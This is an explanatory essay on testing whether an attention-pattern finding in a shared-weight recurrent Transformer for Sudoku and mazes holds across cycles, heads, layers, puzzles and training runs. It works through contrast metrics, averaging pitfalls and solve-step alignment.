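# Testing whether an attention finding is a one-off: cycles, heads, layers, puzzles and controls

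## The attention finding and the ways it could be a one-off

Interpretability research aims to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals as well as its answers. Much of it deals with the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, and in particular with attention, the step in which each part of the input draws information from the other parts. Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1, so a researcher can easily plot them as a coloured grid, notice a pattern and name it. Checking whether the pattern also appears on other inputs, elsewhere in the network, or in a second network trained the same way takes much more work.

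Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, trained a small Transformer to solve Sudoku and mazes. They report that a single set of weights attends in two different ways, depending on which of two internal states it is updating. The model doesn't write down intermediate steps. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a closely related model in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* and note that this kind of reasoning lacks a written record, which would be the most accessible way to audit it. Researchers have to examine the model's internals instead. Attention maps are among the easiest internals to read, but they are also easy to misread.

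### Attention weights, heads and layers

A Transformer represents its input as a row of positions, each holding a vector (a list of numbers). The input for a Sudoku grid has one position for each of the 81 cells, plus extra positions at the front, called prefix tokens, that don't correspond to any cell.

In the attention step the network multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices. The results are a query, a key and a value. The dot product of cell i's query with cell j's key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns all of cell i's scores into weights:

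weight from i to j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of k), summed over every position k

The weights for one query are never negative and add up to 1. If there were only three keys, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cell i receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A weight of 0.67 means that about two thirds of the mixture comes from one place, but that place's share of the effect can be different, because a large weight on a value close to zero changes very little. Shen and colleagues call attention weights only a partial view of the computation.

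A head is one such calculation with its own three matrices. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, then a small network that processes each position separately, and a Transformer stacks several layers. For each input, each head in each layer produces one attention map, which has a row of weights for every position. The usual heatmap of "where this cell attends" shows one row of one map.

An ordinary Transformer runs its input through its layers once. A recurrent Transformer uses the same layers repeatedly, updating a stored internal state on each pass. Because the state changes while the weights stay fixed, a head produces a new attention map on every pass, so any description of what a head does must specify which pass it refers to.

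### Asymmetric Input Recurrence

Shen and colleagues call their model Asymmetric Input Recurrence, or AIR. It stores two states, z_L and z_H, each with a vector for every position. Write x for the encoded puzzle, f for the Transformer and θ for its weights. The two kinds of update are:

L-update: z_L ← f(z_L + z_H + x; θ)

H-update: z_H ← f(z_H + z_L; θ)

The L-update and H-update use the same f and the same θ. The only difference built into the rule is that the L-update receives the puzzle and the H-update does not. Each cycle consists of six updates in the fixed order L, L, H, L, L, H. The model carries both states from one cycle to the next and runs up to 16 cycles per puzzle. A learned rule can stop it earlier.

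The Transformer has four layers with eight heads each, and layers and heads are numbered from 0. An output layer decodes z_H into a digit for each cell, which gives the model's answer. Training compares only the decoded z_H with the correct solution, so it shapes z_L only through its effect on z_H. When Shen and colleagues apply the same output layer to both states halfway through, z_H decodes to a complete board, often with mistakes, while z_L decodes to a board with some cells still blank. Over five training runs, the default model solves 60.0% of 422,786 held-out Sudokus and 71.0% of 1,000 held-out mazes.

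AIR's design builds directly on two earlier models. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the two states and the training recipe, but gave each state its own network. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the pair with one shared two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model, and argued that z_H is simply the current proposed solution. Two styles of attention would not be very surprising with separate networks, since each could learn its own, but in AIR the same matrices have to produce both.

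Sixteen cycles of six updates make 96 passes through the layers. Each pass produces 32 attention maps, one per head per layer, for a total of up to 3,072 maps for a single puzzle.

### The claims and the three contrasts

Shen and colleagues claim that L-updates attend more locally than H-updates on both Sudoku and mazes. They also claim that on Sudoku, L-updates put extra attention on cells that currently break the rules, mainly in the deeper layers.

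Both claims depend on the definition of "local". The query cell is the blank cell whose attention is being measured. In Sudoku, its neighbourhood is the 20 cells that share a row, column or box with it: eight in its row, eight in its column, and the other four in its box. "Local" here therefore means connected by a rule, which is only loosely related to distance on the page. A cell at the far end of the row is local, even though a cell two steps away diagonally may not be.

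A cell is violated if its digit, decoded from z_H at that moment, clashes with another digit in its row, column or box. If a row holds two 7s, both cells are violated, although one of them may be correct. A cell with a wrong digit is not violated if the digit clashes with nothing. Shen and colleagues call a query cell violation-adjacent if its neighbourhood contains at least one violated cell, and a control query if it contains none.

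For each query cell q they compute three contrasts between an L-update and an H-update. Let p(q,k) be the weight that one head gives from q to cell k. The neighbourhood contrast compares how much weight lands inside the neighbourhood:

mass(q) = Σ p(q,k), summed over the cells k in q's neighbourhood

Δ_nbr(q) = mass under L − mass under H

A positive value means that the L-update places more of its attention in the neighbourhood. The entropy contrast ignores location and measures how concentrated the attention is:

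entropy(q) = −Σ p′(q,k) log p′(q,k) / log 81, summed over all 81 cells

Δ_ent(q) = entropy under H − entropy under L

Here p′ is p rescaled to sum to 1 over the 81 cells. Dividing by log 81 puts entropy on a scale from 0, when all the weight is on one cell, to 1, when every cell has equal weight. Weight spread evenly over any 20 cells gives about 0.68. Lower entropy means higher concentration, so the subtraction is reversed to H minus L, and a positive value still means that L is more concentrated.

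The violation contrast repeats the first calculation on a smaller set:

viol(q) = Σ p(q,k), summed over the violated cells k in q's neighbourhood

Δ_viol(q) = viol under L − viol under H

On control queries this is zero by construction, as there are no violated cells to sum over.

The rescaling in the entropy formula guards against mistaking a shift of attention to the prefix tokens, which are not on the board, for a change in how a query's attention is spread over the board. If H-updates only sent more weight to the prefix tokens, their neighbourhood mass would fall and Δ_nbr would be positive, even if attention over the board had exactly the same shape under both updates. Δ_ent would be zero in that case, so agreement between the two contrasts is stronger evidence than either alone.

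The maze grid has 900 cells, and Shen and colleagues use neighbourhoods of three sizes: the four cells directly beside the query, the eight cells around it, and the 5×5 window centred on it. To compare sizes fairly, they divide the difference in mass by the number of cells in the neighbourhood. They use wrongly decoded cells in place of violated ones. These are different kinds of error, because a Sudoku clash can be found in the model's own board, while a maze cell is wrong only relative to a solution that the model does not have.

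### One cell in puzzle p0121

The opening example in Shen and colleagues' Sudoku analysis comes from test puzzle p0121. It concerns head 1 of layer 0 in cycle 2, and the query cell in row 2, column 6. The query cell's neighbourhood consists of the rest of row 2, the rest of column 6, and the four remaining cells of the top middle box. At least one of these cells is violated.

In the L-update about 0.81 of the attention falls inside the neighbourhood, and in the H-update about 0.24. So

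Δ_nbr = 0.81 − 0.24 = 0.57

The neighbourhood covers 20 of the 81 cells, so attention spread evenly over the board would place 20/81, or about 0.25, inside it. The H-update is almost exactly at that level, at 0.24, and the L-update is at more than three times that level. The H-update's attention could still be uneven, with most of it concentrated on a few cells outside the neighbourhood, and only the entropy can distinguish these cases. For this query, Shen and colleagues report that entropy is lower under L and that L also puts more weight on the violated cells.

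The picture is striking, and the size of its effect is unusual. At the same layer, Δ_nbr for violation-adjacent queries averages 0.017 over all eight heads and many puzzles, and the average Δ_viol has the opposite sign to the one in the picture.

In *One model, two roles*, a web page about the work for a wider audience, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) say that the geometry is "not cherry-picked" because the same pattern recurs on other puzzles and queries. The paper includes three such examples. Each comes from a different puzzle, query cell and head, but all three are from layer 0 and from cycles 2 and 4. They show that the pattern is not confined to p0121, but three examples selected for display cannot show how often it occurs. A puzzle with 17 given cells, the number Shen and colleagues state for their data, has 64 blank ones. With eight sampled cycles, four layers and eight heads, that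 allows up to 16,384 comparisons of this sort in one puzzle, and among so many a few dramatic ones would probably turn up even if the typical difference were zero.

### What could be wrong with the picture

The gap may not appear outside the cell, head, layer and cycle where it was measured. It might be specific to this query cell, whose surroundings happened to contain a clash. It might also be specific to head 1, since each head learns its own matrices and the other seven may behave differently. Layer 0 works directly on the sum of the states and, in an L-update, the raw puzzle encoding, while later layers work on what earlier layers have already mixed, so a pattern at layer 0 is weak evidence about layer 3. Cycle 2 is early in the solving process, when the board may still be full of mistakes, and attention could look quite different once the board has settled.

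A finding could also be specific to one puzzle, even if it holds across many of that puzzle's query cells. All the cells of a puzzle share the same clues, stored states and mistakes, so sixty queries from p0121 are far from sixty independent observations. Treating them as independent leads to far too much confidence in the finding.

The finding could also be specific to one training run. Training starts from random weights, so a second run of the same recipe produces a different network, and head 1 in one run has no particular relation to head 1 in another. Behaviour can differ too. When Shen and colleagues freeze z_L on Sudoku and watch how much z_H changes, the direction of the effect depends on the run. Attention might vary less between runs, but checking that requires looking at several.

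A pattern can pass all of these checks and still have a more mundane explanation than the one proposed. The claim about violated cells is the clearest example. Suppose that 4 of the 20 neighbourhood cells are violated, and that both updates spread their attention evenly within the neighbourhood, regardless of violations. With the masses from p0121, the L-update puts 0.81 × 4/20 = 0.162 on the violated cells and the H-update puts 0.24 × 4/20 = 0.048. Δ_viol is then 0.114, clearly positive, only because the L-update puts more of its attention in the neighbourhood. Testing more puzzles would only measure this difference more precisely. It would help to compare violated and non-violated cells within the same neighbourhood.

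The difference in locality could also have simpler explanations. Shen and colleagues compare the first L-update of a cycle with the first H-update, which comes third, after z_L has changed twice. Some of the difference could therefore reflect position in the cycle rather than the type of update. The architecture might also produce a difference before the model has learned anything. Wang and colleagues tested this possibility for a different measurement, the number of dimensions each state of their model effectively uses, by repeating it on an untrained copy with random weights. The difference between the two states nearly disappeared, so the architecture alone did not explain it in their case.

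Finally, the pattern could be real, general and correctly described, but make no difference to the answer. Rodrigues and Kang give a good reason to take this possibility seriously. Using simple linear classifiers, they could decode facts about the Sudoku constraints from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's z_H with roughly 90% accuracy. But removing the directions those classifiers relied on hurt performance no more than removing random directions, so they found no sign that the model depended on those directions in particular. Attention weights are more directly involved in the model's computation than a classifier trained afterwards, because they determine what moves from cell to cell. Still, later layers may discard or override what arrives, and a heatmap doesn't show whether they do.

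Each doubt calls for its own check:

| Doubt about the picture | Check |
|---|---|
| The gap appears in one cycle only | Follow the same query cell from cycle to cycle |
| It belongs to one head or one layer | Measure every head and every layer |
| It belongs to one query cell or one puzzle | Average within each puzzle, then compute a confidence interval over puzzles |
| It has a duller cause, such as locality alone | Compare with cases where the claimed effect should be absent |
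| It makes no difference to the answer | Alter the attention and measure how well the model still solves |
| It belongs to one training run | Repeat the analysis on models trained from other random starting points |

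## Following one query across recurrent cycles

The picture from p0121 shows cycle 2, and the model may run fourteen more. The simplest check is to follow one query cell and see whether the L-update is still more local than the H-update in later cycles. Shen and colleagues call this temporal persistence, and they publish one trace each for Sudoku and mazes.

A trace keeps the puzzle, the query cell, the head and the layer fixed. The procedure is short:

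1. Run the model on the puzzle and store the attention maps from every pass.
2. In each cycle, take the query cell's row from the L-update's map and from the H-update's map.
3. Compute the contrasts Δ_nbr and Δ_ent from those two rows.
4. Put the values in order of cycle and check whether the sign ever changes.

Only the two stored states differ from one cycle to the next, so any change in the contrasts comes from them. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped Transformers on inputs longer than those in training, labels each map by pass, layer and head. For AIR, the label must also include the type of update.

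Δ_nbr is better than Δ_viol for following one query across cycles. A cell's 20 neighbours never change, so Δ_nbr measures the same thing in cycle 2 and in cycle 12. The set of violated cells changes whenever the decoded board changes. Δ_viol can therefore shrink to zero because the clashes have gone, even if the head still works the same way. A query cell that was violation-adjacent in cycle 2 may also be a control query by cycle 12.

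### The two published traces

The Sudoku trace follows head 5 of layer 0 in puzzle p0829, for the cell in row 1, column 9. The maze trace follows head 7 of layer 0 in puzzle p0040, for the cell in row 19, column 15. In both traces, which run from cycle 2 to cycle 15, attention in the L-update repeatedly returns to the cell's neighbourhood, while attention in the H-update stays broader. Shen and colleagues conclude that this "rules out" a difference that exists in only one cycle.

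The conclusion holds for these two query cells. A single query with the gap in several cycles is enough to refute the claim that the gap never lasts more than one. But two traces, like the pictures chosen for display, can't show how often this happens, because someone could find two like these even if only one query in fifty had a lasting gap.

How the query was chosen affects what the trace can show, but Shen and colleagues give no rule for choosing it. The maze trace reuses the cell from their first maze picture, where the L-update in cycle 4 puts almost all of its attention on the four adjacent cells. If they picked that cell because cycle 4 looked clear, the gap in cycle 4 is probably larger than usual, but the other cycles still count as a test, since luck in cycle 4 would not by itself produce a gap in cycle 12. If they looked through many whole traces and kept the cleanest, none of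 the cycles is a fresh test.

None of the three Sudoku pictures shows the puzzle, cell and head used in the Sudoku trace, so readers can't see what happens to the 0.81 against 0.24 in p0121 after cycle 2. It would be better to select queries using cycle 2 alone, or at random, and then publish the later cycles for all of them, including the ones that lose the effect.

### Which cycles and which updates

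Shen and colleagues also average their contrasts over many puzzles, and for this they read cycles 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 15. Seven of the eight are even. Imagine a contrast of +0.10 in every even cycle and −0.10 in every odd one. Its mean over all sixteen cycles is zero, but the sampled mean is

(7 × 0.10 − 0.10) / 8 = 0.075

which would look like a steady positive effect. Cycles 14 and 15 are the only consecutive pair in the sample, so they offer the only direct view of such an alternation, and averaging them in with the rest throws it away.

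Recurrent networks can alternate in this way. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) describes a maze solver called DT-Net whose internal state, for most mazes of every size tested, eventually alternates between two points. Given more than 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solves the mazes perfectly even though its state keeps alternating. Sampling that state at every second iteration would show no movement. A second network in the study, PI-Net, always settled to a single point, so the behaviour depends on the model.

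Failure to settle to a fixed point seems to be rare in looped language models, which reuse a block of layers several times before predicting each word. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified the long-run behaviour of every token in the test set of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In Huginn, a model that loops four layers, about 0.02% of tokens failed to settle when the model had no system prompt, and 0.14% failed with a long one. They set their detection thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them. Reading the odd cycles would answer the question for AIR with almost no extra work.

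The analysis also covers only two of the six updates in each cycle (L, L, H, L, L, H), the first L-update and the first H-update. Since it covers eight of the sixteen cycles, it includes 16 of the 96 passes through the layers. It omits the last L-update and the last H-update of each cycle, the only ones through which Shen and colleagues compute gradients during training. They also decode the answer from the state that the last H-update produces. All six updates share the same weights, so the first and last L-updates may well have similar attention patterns, but this is an assumption.

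Findings about Huginn can depend heavily on where in the loop one looks. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the model on 100 small arithmetic questions with sixteen passes through its four recurrent blocks, R1 to R4. After every block, they decoded the state and recorded how highly the model's eventual answer ranked among all possible tokens. They used both the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly to the state, and the coda lens, which first sends the state through the model's two closing layers.

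With the logit lens, the answer ranked well after most blocks and badly after R4, in pass after pass. With the coda lens, it ranked well after R4 and badly after the others. Someone who sampled only R4 could have drawn a smooth, persistent curve with either lens and reached opposite conclusions. Lu and colleagues measured decoded tokens rather than attention, so their result doesn't show that AIR's attention varies in this way, but it does show that a reading can repeat in every cycle and still describe only one position in the loop.

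Reading all six updates would also help test whether the first H-update differs from the first L-update only because it comes later in the cycle. The first H-update sits between the second and third L-updates. Attention should broaden from the second L-update to the H-update whether the cause is drift over the cycle or the type of update. At the third L-update, it should stay broad or broaden further if the cause is drift, but narrow again if the cause is the type of update.

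### Curves by cycle, and the share of queries that never change sign

An average over cycles can also hide a change of sign. If a contrast is +0.30 in cycles 2 and 4 and −0.02 in the other six, its mean is (0.60 − 0.12) / 8 = +0.06, even though the contrast is negative in three quarters of the sampled cycles.

Lu and colleagues found a similar reversal in Huginn. On 67 questions that the model answered correctly, they tracked the ranks of the final and intermediate results (7 and 6 for 2 × 3 + 1). For most questions, the two ranks switched order at around step 6. They leave the explanation open, but averaging over the sixteen steps would have hidden the switch.

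The obvious improvement is a separate mean for each cycle. For cycle c,

m(c) = mean over puzzles of [ mean over the puzzle's query cells of Δ_nbr(q, c) ]

Plotting m(c) for all sixteen cycles would show whether the effect alternates, reverses, or fades. The plot should use the same query cells at every cycle. If it instead used only the queries that are violation-adjacent at each cycle, queries would drop out as the model repaired the board, and by the late cycles most of those left would come from puzzles the model is failing.

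The curve can still hide differences between queries. If half the queries were positive in odd cycles and negative in even ones, and the other half did the opposite, m(c) would be flat at zero even though every query kept flipping. If a few queries had very large contrasts, m(c) could be positive in every cycle while most queries were negative. We can detect both cases by recording whether each query's Δ_nbr is positive in every cycle, negative in every cycle, or mixed, and reporting all three shares.

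The shares of queries that are always positive, always negative and mixed should be reported separately. If 55% were always positive, 40% always negative and 5% mixed, then 95% would have a persistent sign, but that figure would badly mislead a reader who took it to mean that L-updates are generally more local. Two reference cases help in judging the shares. If the sign in each of eight cycles were an independent coin toss, about 1 query in 256 would be positive every time. If the later cycles merely copied the earlier ones, every query would keep its sign. Contrasts very close to zero can change sign for trivial reasons, so it would be sensible to repeat the count with a small band around zero treated as no difference.

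Other work on looped models comes closer to this. *SpiralFormer* (2026) describes a language model that processes text at a different resolution in each loop, and it gives the distributions of attention entropy and local attention for each loop. It measures these on 500 sequences, both for all heads and for the heads that vary most. However, it averages each head's values over the sequences before plotting, so the plots show the spread between heads. The paper doesn't give the share of individual queries that follow the trend.

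*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) uses a movement ratio to measure how much each head's role changes across iterations. The paper summarises a head's attention at each iteration as a fingerprint, then divides the distance the fingerprint moves across iterations by the distance between different heads' fingerprints. A ratio near 0 means the head keeps a fixed role, and a ratio near 1 means it has no stable identity. None of the language models tested had heads that switched roles, but the measurement covered only the last layer of the looped block, and the paper cites earlier work that found switching in looped vision models.

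AIR would need two such ratios, since the claim is that a head changes its behaviour between the L-update and the H-update but keeps each behaviour from cycle to cycle. One ratio would measure movement between the two types of update within a cycle, and the other movement between cycles for the same type of update. If the claim is right, the movement within a cycle should be clearly larger.

### When later cycles repeat earlier ones

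The curve may be flat, and nearly every query may keep its sign, only because the model's states have stopped changing. If both states are the same at the start of cycle 9 as they were at the start of cycle 8, the model repeats the same computation, so every attention map is identical to its counterpart in cycle 8 and the gap persists.

Blayney and colleagues prove a version of this for states that have almost stopped. Write X for a layer's input, one row per position, and M for the product of the head's query matrix and the transpose of its key matrix. The attention scores are X M Xᵀ / √d, where d is the length of the query vectors. If the input changes from X_old to X_new = X_old + D, the change in the scores is

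(D M X_newᵀ + X_old M Dᵀ) / √d

Each of the two terms contains D once. If no input is larger than B and M has size κ, each term is at most Bκ‖D‖ / √d. Softmax shrinks differences by at least a factor of two, so

change in attention ≤ (Bκ / √d) × ‖D‖

As D goes to zero, so does the change in attention. But the constant in front of D can be large, so a small movement of the state can still change attention a lot, and it is safer to measure both.

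L and H can still differ after the model settles. Blayney and colleagues also prove that when a looped block of layers reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it reaches its own, possibly different, fixed point. The state then follows the same closed path on every loop. Huginn fits this description, since Blayney and colleagues found that it settles and Lu and colleagues found sharp differences between R4 and its other blocks. AIR could settle in the same way, with one fixed attention map for the first L-update and another for the first H-update. Any gap between the two would then reappear in every later cycle.

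To see how often settling happens, Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models on 256 GSM8K problems and measured each layer's distance from its state after 128 loops. Three models settled quickly, but the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In all four models, each layer's attention patterns were very similar from loop to loop over the first eight loops. Ouro's patterns then moved away in later loops, so similarity over eight loops does not guarantee similarity later. These comparisons average over heads, so they are less informative about any single head than the movement ratio is.

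The closest evidence for AIR comes from Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*. They ran trained Tiny Recursive Models, the shared-network design that AIR builds on, on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. One of their steps corresponds to one cycle in AIR, though it contains more updates. The attention model had solved 59.2% of the puzzles by step 16 and 87.5% by step 512, so 283 of the 408 puzzles that counted as failures at step 16 were unfinished.

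They measured movement as the relative change of a state from one step to the next:

δ_L(t) = ‖z_L(t) − z_L(t−1)‖ / ‖z_L(t−1)‖

At step 16, the end of the normal run, the median δ_L was 0.025 for puzzles the model had already solved (early solvers) and 0.763 for puzzles it would solve later (late solvers). The L-state had almost stopped changing on early solvers, but on late solvers it was still changing by about three quarters of its own length per step.

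If AIR behaves similarly, a persistent gap means different things for solved and unsolved puzzles. On a solved puzzle, most of the trace may be copies of the same state. Krishna and colleagues studied a second version of the model, which has no attention layers, and report that its early solvers first reach the solution at a median of step 3. With that timing, seven of the eight cycles that Shen and colleagues sample would come after the solution. On an unsolved puzzle, a gap that keeps its sign while the state changes this much is far more impressive. AIR leaves roughly 40% of its Sudokus unsolved, so there are plenty to analyze. The analysis would only need to report persistence separately for cycles with high and low δ_L.

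The maze trace looks more exposed to this problem. In a maze version of the Tiny Recursive Model, Krishna and colleagues found that 800 of 1,000 mazes already matched the reference solution at step 3. By step 16, the median δ_L on the mazes that matched at the end was about 0.0000014. Of the 212 mazes that failed to match at step 16, 191 contained a valid path by a different route, and their states had also stopped moving, with a median δ_L of about 0.000004. So although p0040 did not yet match the reference in cycle 4, because a cell beside the traced one was wrongly decoded, its state may already have stopped moving. AIR is a different model with its own trained weights, though, and p0040 may have kept changing for longer. Plotting δ_L under the trace would show how many of its cycles carry new information.

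### Lining puzzles up on the step that solves them

Puzzles finish at very different times. Among the late solvers in the 512-step runs, the median first solution came at step 62, and the middle half fell between steps 33 and 130. A curve plotted by cycle number therefore mixes finished and unfinished puzzles at every point, in proportions that change along the curve.

Suppose five puzzles each have a contrast of 0.20 until they are solved and 0.05 afterwards, and they are solved in cycles 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. The average contrast per cycle falls in five steps of 0.03. This looks like a gradual decline over the run, although each puzzle's contrast drops in a single step.

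Krishna and colleagues avoid this by giving each puzzle its own clock. If τ is the first step at which the decoded board is exactly correct, they plot everything against

r = t − τ

so that r = 0 is the solving step for every puzzle, negative values come before it and positive values after. In the example above, all five drops of 0.15 would then fall on r = 0.

The attention model's aligned curves show a sharp jump that the ordinary curves blur. Among late solvers, the median relative change of the H-state rises from 0.238 at r = −1 to 0.878 at r = 0, then falls steeply. In 99.3% of these puzzles, the H-state changes more at the solving step than at any earlier step. The same is true of the L-state in only about 35% of cases. Krishna and colleagues found that the H-state moved much less at earlier steps that changed the decoded board without solving it. This suggests that the jump at τ, where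 the board changes by definition, is not due to the board change alone.

Counting steps relative to τ doesn't suit every puzzle. The 125 Sudokus that the attention model never solved have no τ, so they need a separate curve by ordinary step number. The model also found and then lost the solution to 16 of the 875 solved Sudokus, though it recovered all 16 by step 512. Of the 806 mazes that matched the reference at some point, 18 no longer matched it at step 16.

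AIR's short run is a bigger obstacle. Krishna and colleagues compare the eight steps before the solution with the eight steps that begin at it, so in a run of sixteen cycles both windows fit only if the puzzle is solved in exactly cycle 9. The windows could be shorter, or the run could be longer. A longer run requires raising the step limit, because the Tiny Recursive Model's evaluation code halts the model at the last permitted step and starts from a fresh state on the next call. Krishna and colleagues raised the limit to 512 to get one uninterrupted run.

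Applying the method to attention would mean replacing movement with Δ_nbr and measuring how the contrast changes around r = 0. The published averages give a reason to do this. At layer 3, Shen and colleagues report a mean Δ_nbr of 0.244 for control queries and 0.037 for violation-adjacent ones. A correctly solved board contains no violated cells, so every query on it is a control query. Only 489 of the 1,000 test puzzles supplied any control queries, which is close to the share that AIR solves. The largest gap in the Sudoku results therefore quite possibly comes mostly from boards that are already solved.

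An aligned curve could test this. If the gap widens only once the puzzle is solved, L-updates are most local when no work remains, which makes it harder to interpret their locality as a way of finding the answer. A gap that is already wide several cycles earlier, while the state is still changing, would fit that interpretation much better.

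## Checking every head and every layer

Both published traces follow a head in layer 0, and all six attention pictures in the paper come from layer 0 as well. Together they cover four heads on Sudoku and one on mazes, out of 32 in each model, and nothing at all from layers 1, 2 and 3. The way to fill the gap is to measure everything:

1. For each query cell, compute Δ_nbr, Δ_ent and Δ_viol separately in every head.
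2. Average the eight heads of each layer.
3. Average over the query cells and sampled cycles of each puzzle, then over puzzles.
4. Report all four layers, including any in which the effect is missing or reversed.

Shen and colleagues do this for 1,000 test puzzles per task.

For entropy, it matters that each head is measured before the results are averaged. Suppose each of the eight heads puts all its weight on a single cell, a different one for each head. Every head then has an entropy of 0, so the average is also 0. Averaging the eight maps first would give a map with equal weight on eight cells and an entropy of log 8 / log 81, or about 0.47. The layer would then look fairly diffuse, even though each head attends to only one cell.

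### Sudoku: locality in every layer, violations only in the deep ones

| Query cells | Layer | Δ_nbr | Δ_ent | Δ_viol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation-adjacent | 0 | 0.017 | 0.029 | −0.018 |
| | 1 | 0.002 | 0.012 | +0.006 |
| | 2 | 0.040 | 0.056 | +0.028 |
| | 3 | 0.037 | 0.039 | +0.037 |
| Control | 0 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0 |
| | 1 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0 |
| | 2 | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0 |
| | 3 | 0.244 | 0.182 | 0 |

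The violation-adjacent rows draw on 829 puzzles and the control rows on 489. No 95% confidence interval, computed over puzzles, is wider than ±0.002.

All sixteen values of Δ_nbr and Δ_ent are positive, so L-updates are more local and more concentrated than H-updates in every layer. The size of the gap is much less stable. For control queries it is sixteen times as large in layer 3 as in layer 1, and for violation-adjacent queries in layer 1 it is only 0.002, or a fifth of one percentage point of attention. Shen and colleagues call locality "an early and robust property of L-updates". It does appear early, in layer 0, but it almost vanishes in layer 1 before coming back, so only the sign of the gap is robust across layers.

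"Local" and "global" are also relative terms here. Shen and colleagues report that at layer 3, the L-update's neighbourhood mass on control queries is about 47% higher than the H-update's. Combined with the difference of 0.244, this implies a mass of roughly 0.76 for the L-update and 0.52 for the H-update. Attention spread evenly over the board would give 0.25, so even the H-update places about twice that much in the neighbourhood.

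Unlike Δ_nbr, Δ_viol starts negative. It is close to zero in layer 1 and clearly positive only in layers 2 and 3. Violated cells are part of the neighbourhood, so subtracting Δ_viol from Δ_nbr gives the L-update's extra attention to the neighbours that break no rule. In layer 0, the L-update attends more to the neighbourhood as a whole but less to the violated cells in it, so the difference is 0.017 − (−0.018) = 0.035. In layer 3, the difference is 0.037 − 0.037 = 0, so the violated cells receive all of the extra attention.

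The average of the four Δ_viol values is +0.013. A reader given only that average would see a positive effect and miss the reversal. The claim therefore needs to name the layers. In layers 2 and 3, L-updates put more attention on violated cells than H-updates do. A stricter comparison by Shen and colleagues, between violated and other cells of the same neighbourhood, is also positive only in those two layers, though in layer 0 it is near zero rather than negative.

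### Mazes: the same sign, with different weak layers

In the maze table, Δρ is the neighbourhood contrast per cell, and Δ_viol covers the wrongly decoded cells among the four adjacent ones.

| Query cells | Layer | Δρ, 4 cells | Δρ, 8 cells | Δρ, 5×5 | Δ_ent | Δ_viol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-adjacent | 0 | 0.0037 | 0.0028 | 0.0019 | 0.149 | 0.006 |
| | 1 | 0.0085 | 0.0039 | 0.0044 | 0.186 | 0.014 |
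| | 2 | 0.0046 | 0.0047 | 0.0019 | 0.145 | 0.008 |
| | 3 | 0.0412 | 0.0286 | 0.0126 | 0.314 | 0.081 |
| Control | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0031 | 0.0017 | 0.152 | 0 |
| | 1 | 0.0115 | 0.0057 | 0.0045 | 0.208 | 0 |
| | 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0024 | 0.0013 | 0.157 | 0 |
| | 3 | 0.0367 | 0.0270 | 0.0131 | 0.401 | 0 |

These rows use 297 error-adjacent and 746 control puzzles. Every locality value is again positive, for all three neighbourhoods and for entropy. The densities look small because they are per cell. For a query away from the edge of the grid, 0.0412 per cell over four cells adds up to a difference of about 0.165 in attention mass, and 0.0126 per cell over the 24 cells of the 5×5 window adds up to about 0.30.

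Shen and colleagues write that the effect weakens as the neighbourhood grows. This holds strictly in six of the eight rows. In layer 2 of the error-adjacent queries, the four-cell and eight-cell values are nearly equal, and in layer 1 the 5×5 value is slightly higher than the eight-cell one.

On mazes, the four-cell gap is largest in layer 3 and second-largest in layer 1, where the Sudoku gap nearly disappears. The Sudoku and maze models were trained separately, so layer 1 may not have the same function in both.

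The maze Δ_viol is positive in all four layers and largest in layer 3, but it grows in step with locality, so it doesn't show a stronger version of the Sudoku result. Multiplying the four-cell density by four gives the extra mass, and the share of it that falls on wrong cells is about 41%, 41%, 43% and 49% from layer 0 to layer 3. Locality alone would produce a roughly constant share, because the queries are the same in every layer. On Sudoku, the corresponding share is negative in layer 0 and reaches 100% in layer 3, which locality alone does not easily explain. Shen and colleagues reach the same conclusion about mazes by comparing wrong and correct cells within the neighbourhood. They find almost no difference in any layer.

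### What an average over eight heads hides

Every number in both tables is an average over eight heads. Suppose one head in a layer has a Δ_nbr of +0.40 and the other seven have −0.02 each. The average is

(0.40 − 7 × 0.02) / 8 = 0.26 / 8 = +0.0325

which is close to the published values for layers 2 and 3 on violation-adjacent queries. Leave the strong head out and the average is −0.02. A layer with eight heads at +0.0325 each would have exactly the same entry in the table, but only in that layer would it be right to say that heads attend more locally during L-updates.

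The published figures give some reason to worry about this. Head 1 of layer 0 has a gap of 0.57 in the picture from p0121, while the layer average for violation-adjacent queries is 0.017. If head 1 had that gap on every query, the other seven heads would have to average

(8 × 0.017 − 0.57) / 7 = −0.062

to bring the layer down to 0.017. So either the picture shows an unusually extreme query for head 1, or other heads in the layer lean the opposite way. Both could be true, and the averages can't separate them.

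An equal-weighted average also ignores differences in how much each head matters, which can be large. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments that switch off heads one at a time. In BERT, an early language model with 144 heads, most heads contributed little to performance. Some heads with high attention weights were dispensable, and some less prominent ones were critical. A layer average could therefore mainly reflect heads that hardly affect the answer.

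The most informative remedy is to show all 32 values in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. *SpiralFormer* has such a grid for the range of each head's attention statistics across loops. The large changes are concentrated in particular regions of the grid, which an average per layer would have made harder to see.

Reporting the share of heads with a positive contrast also helps. In the invented layer, it is one in eight. The share ignores the size of each contrast, though, so a head at +0.001 counts as much as one at +0.40.

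A leave-one-out average recomputes the layer's mean eight times, omitting a different head each time:

mean without head h = (8 × mean − value of head h) / 7

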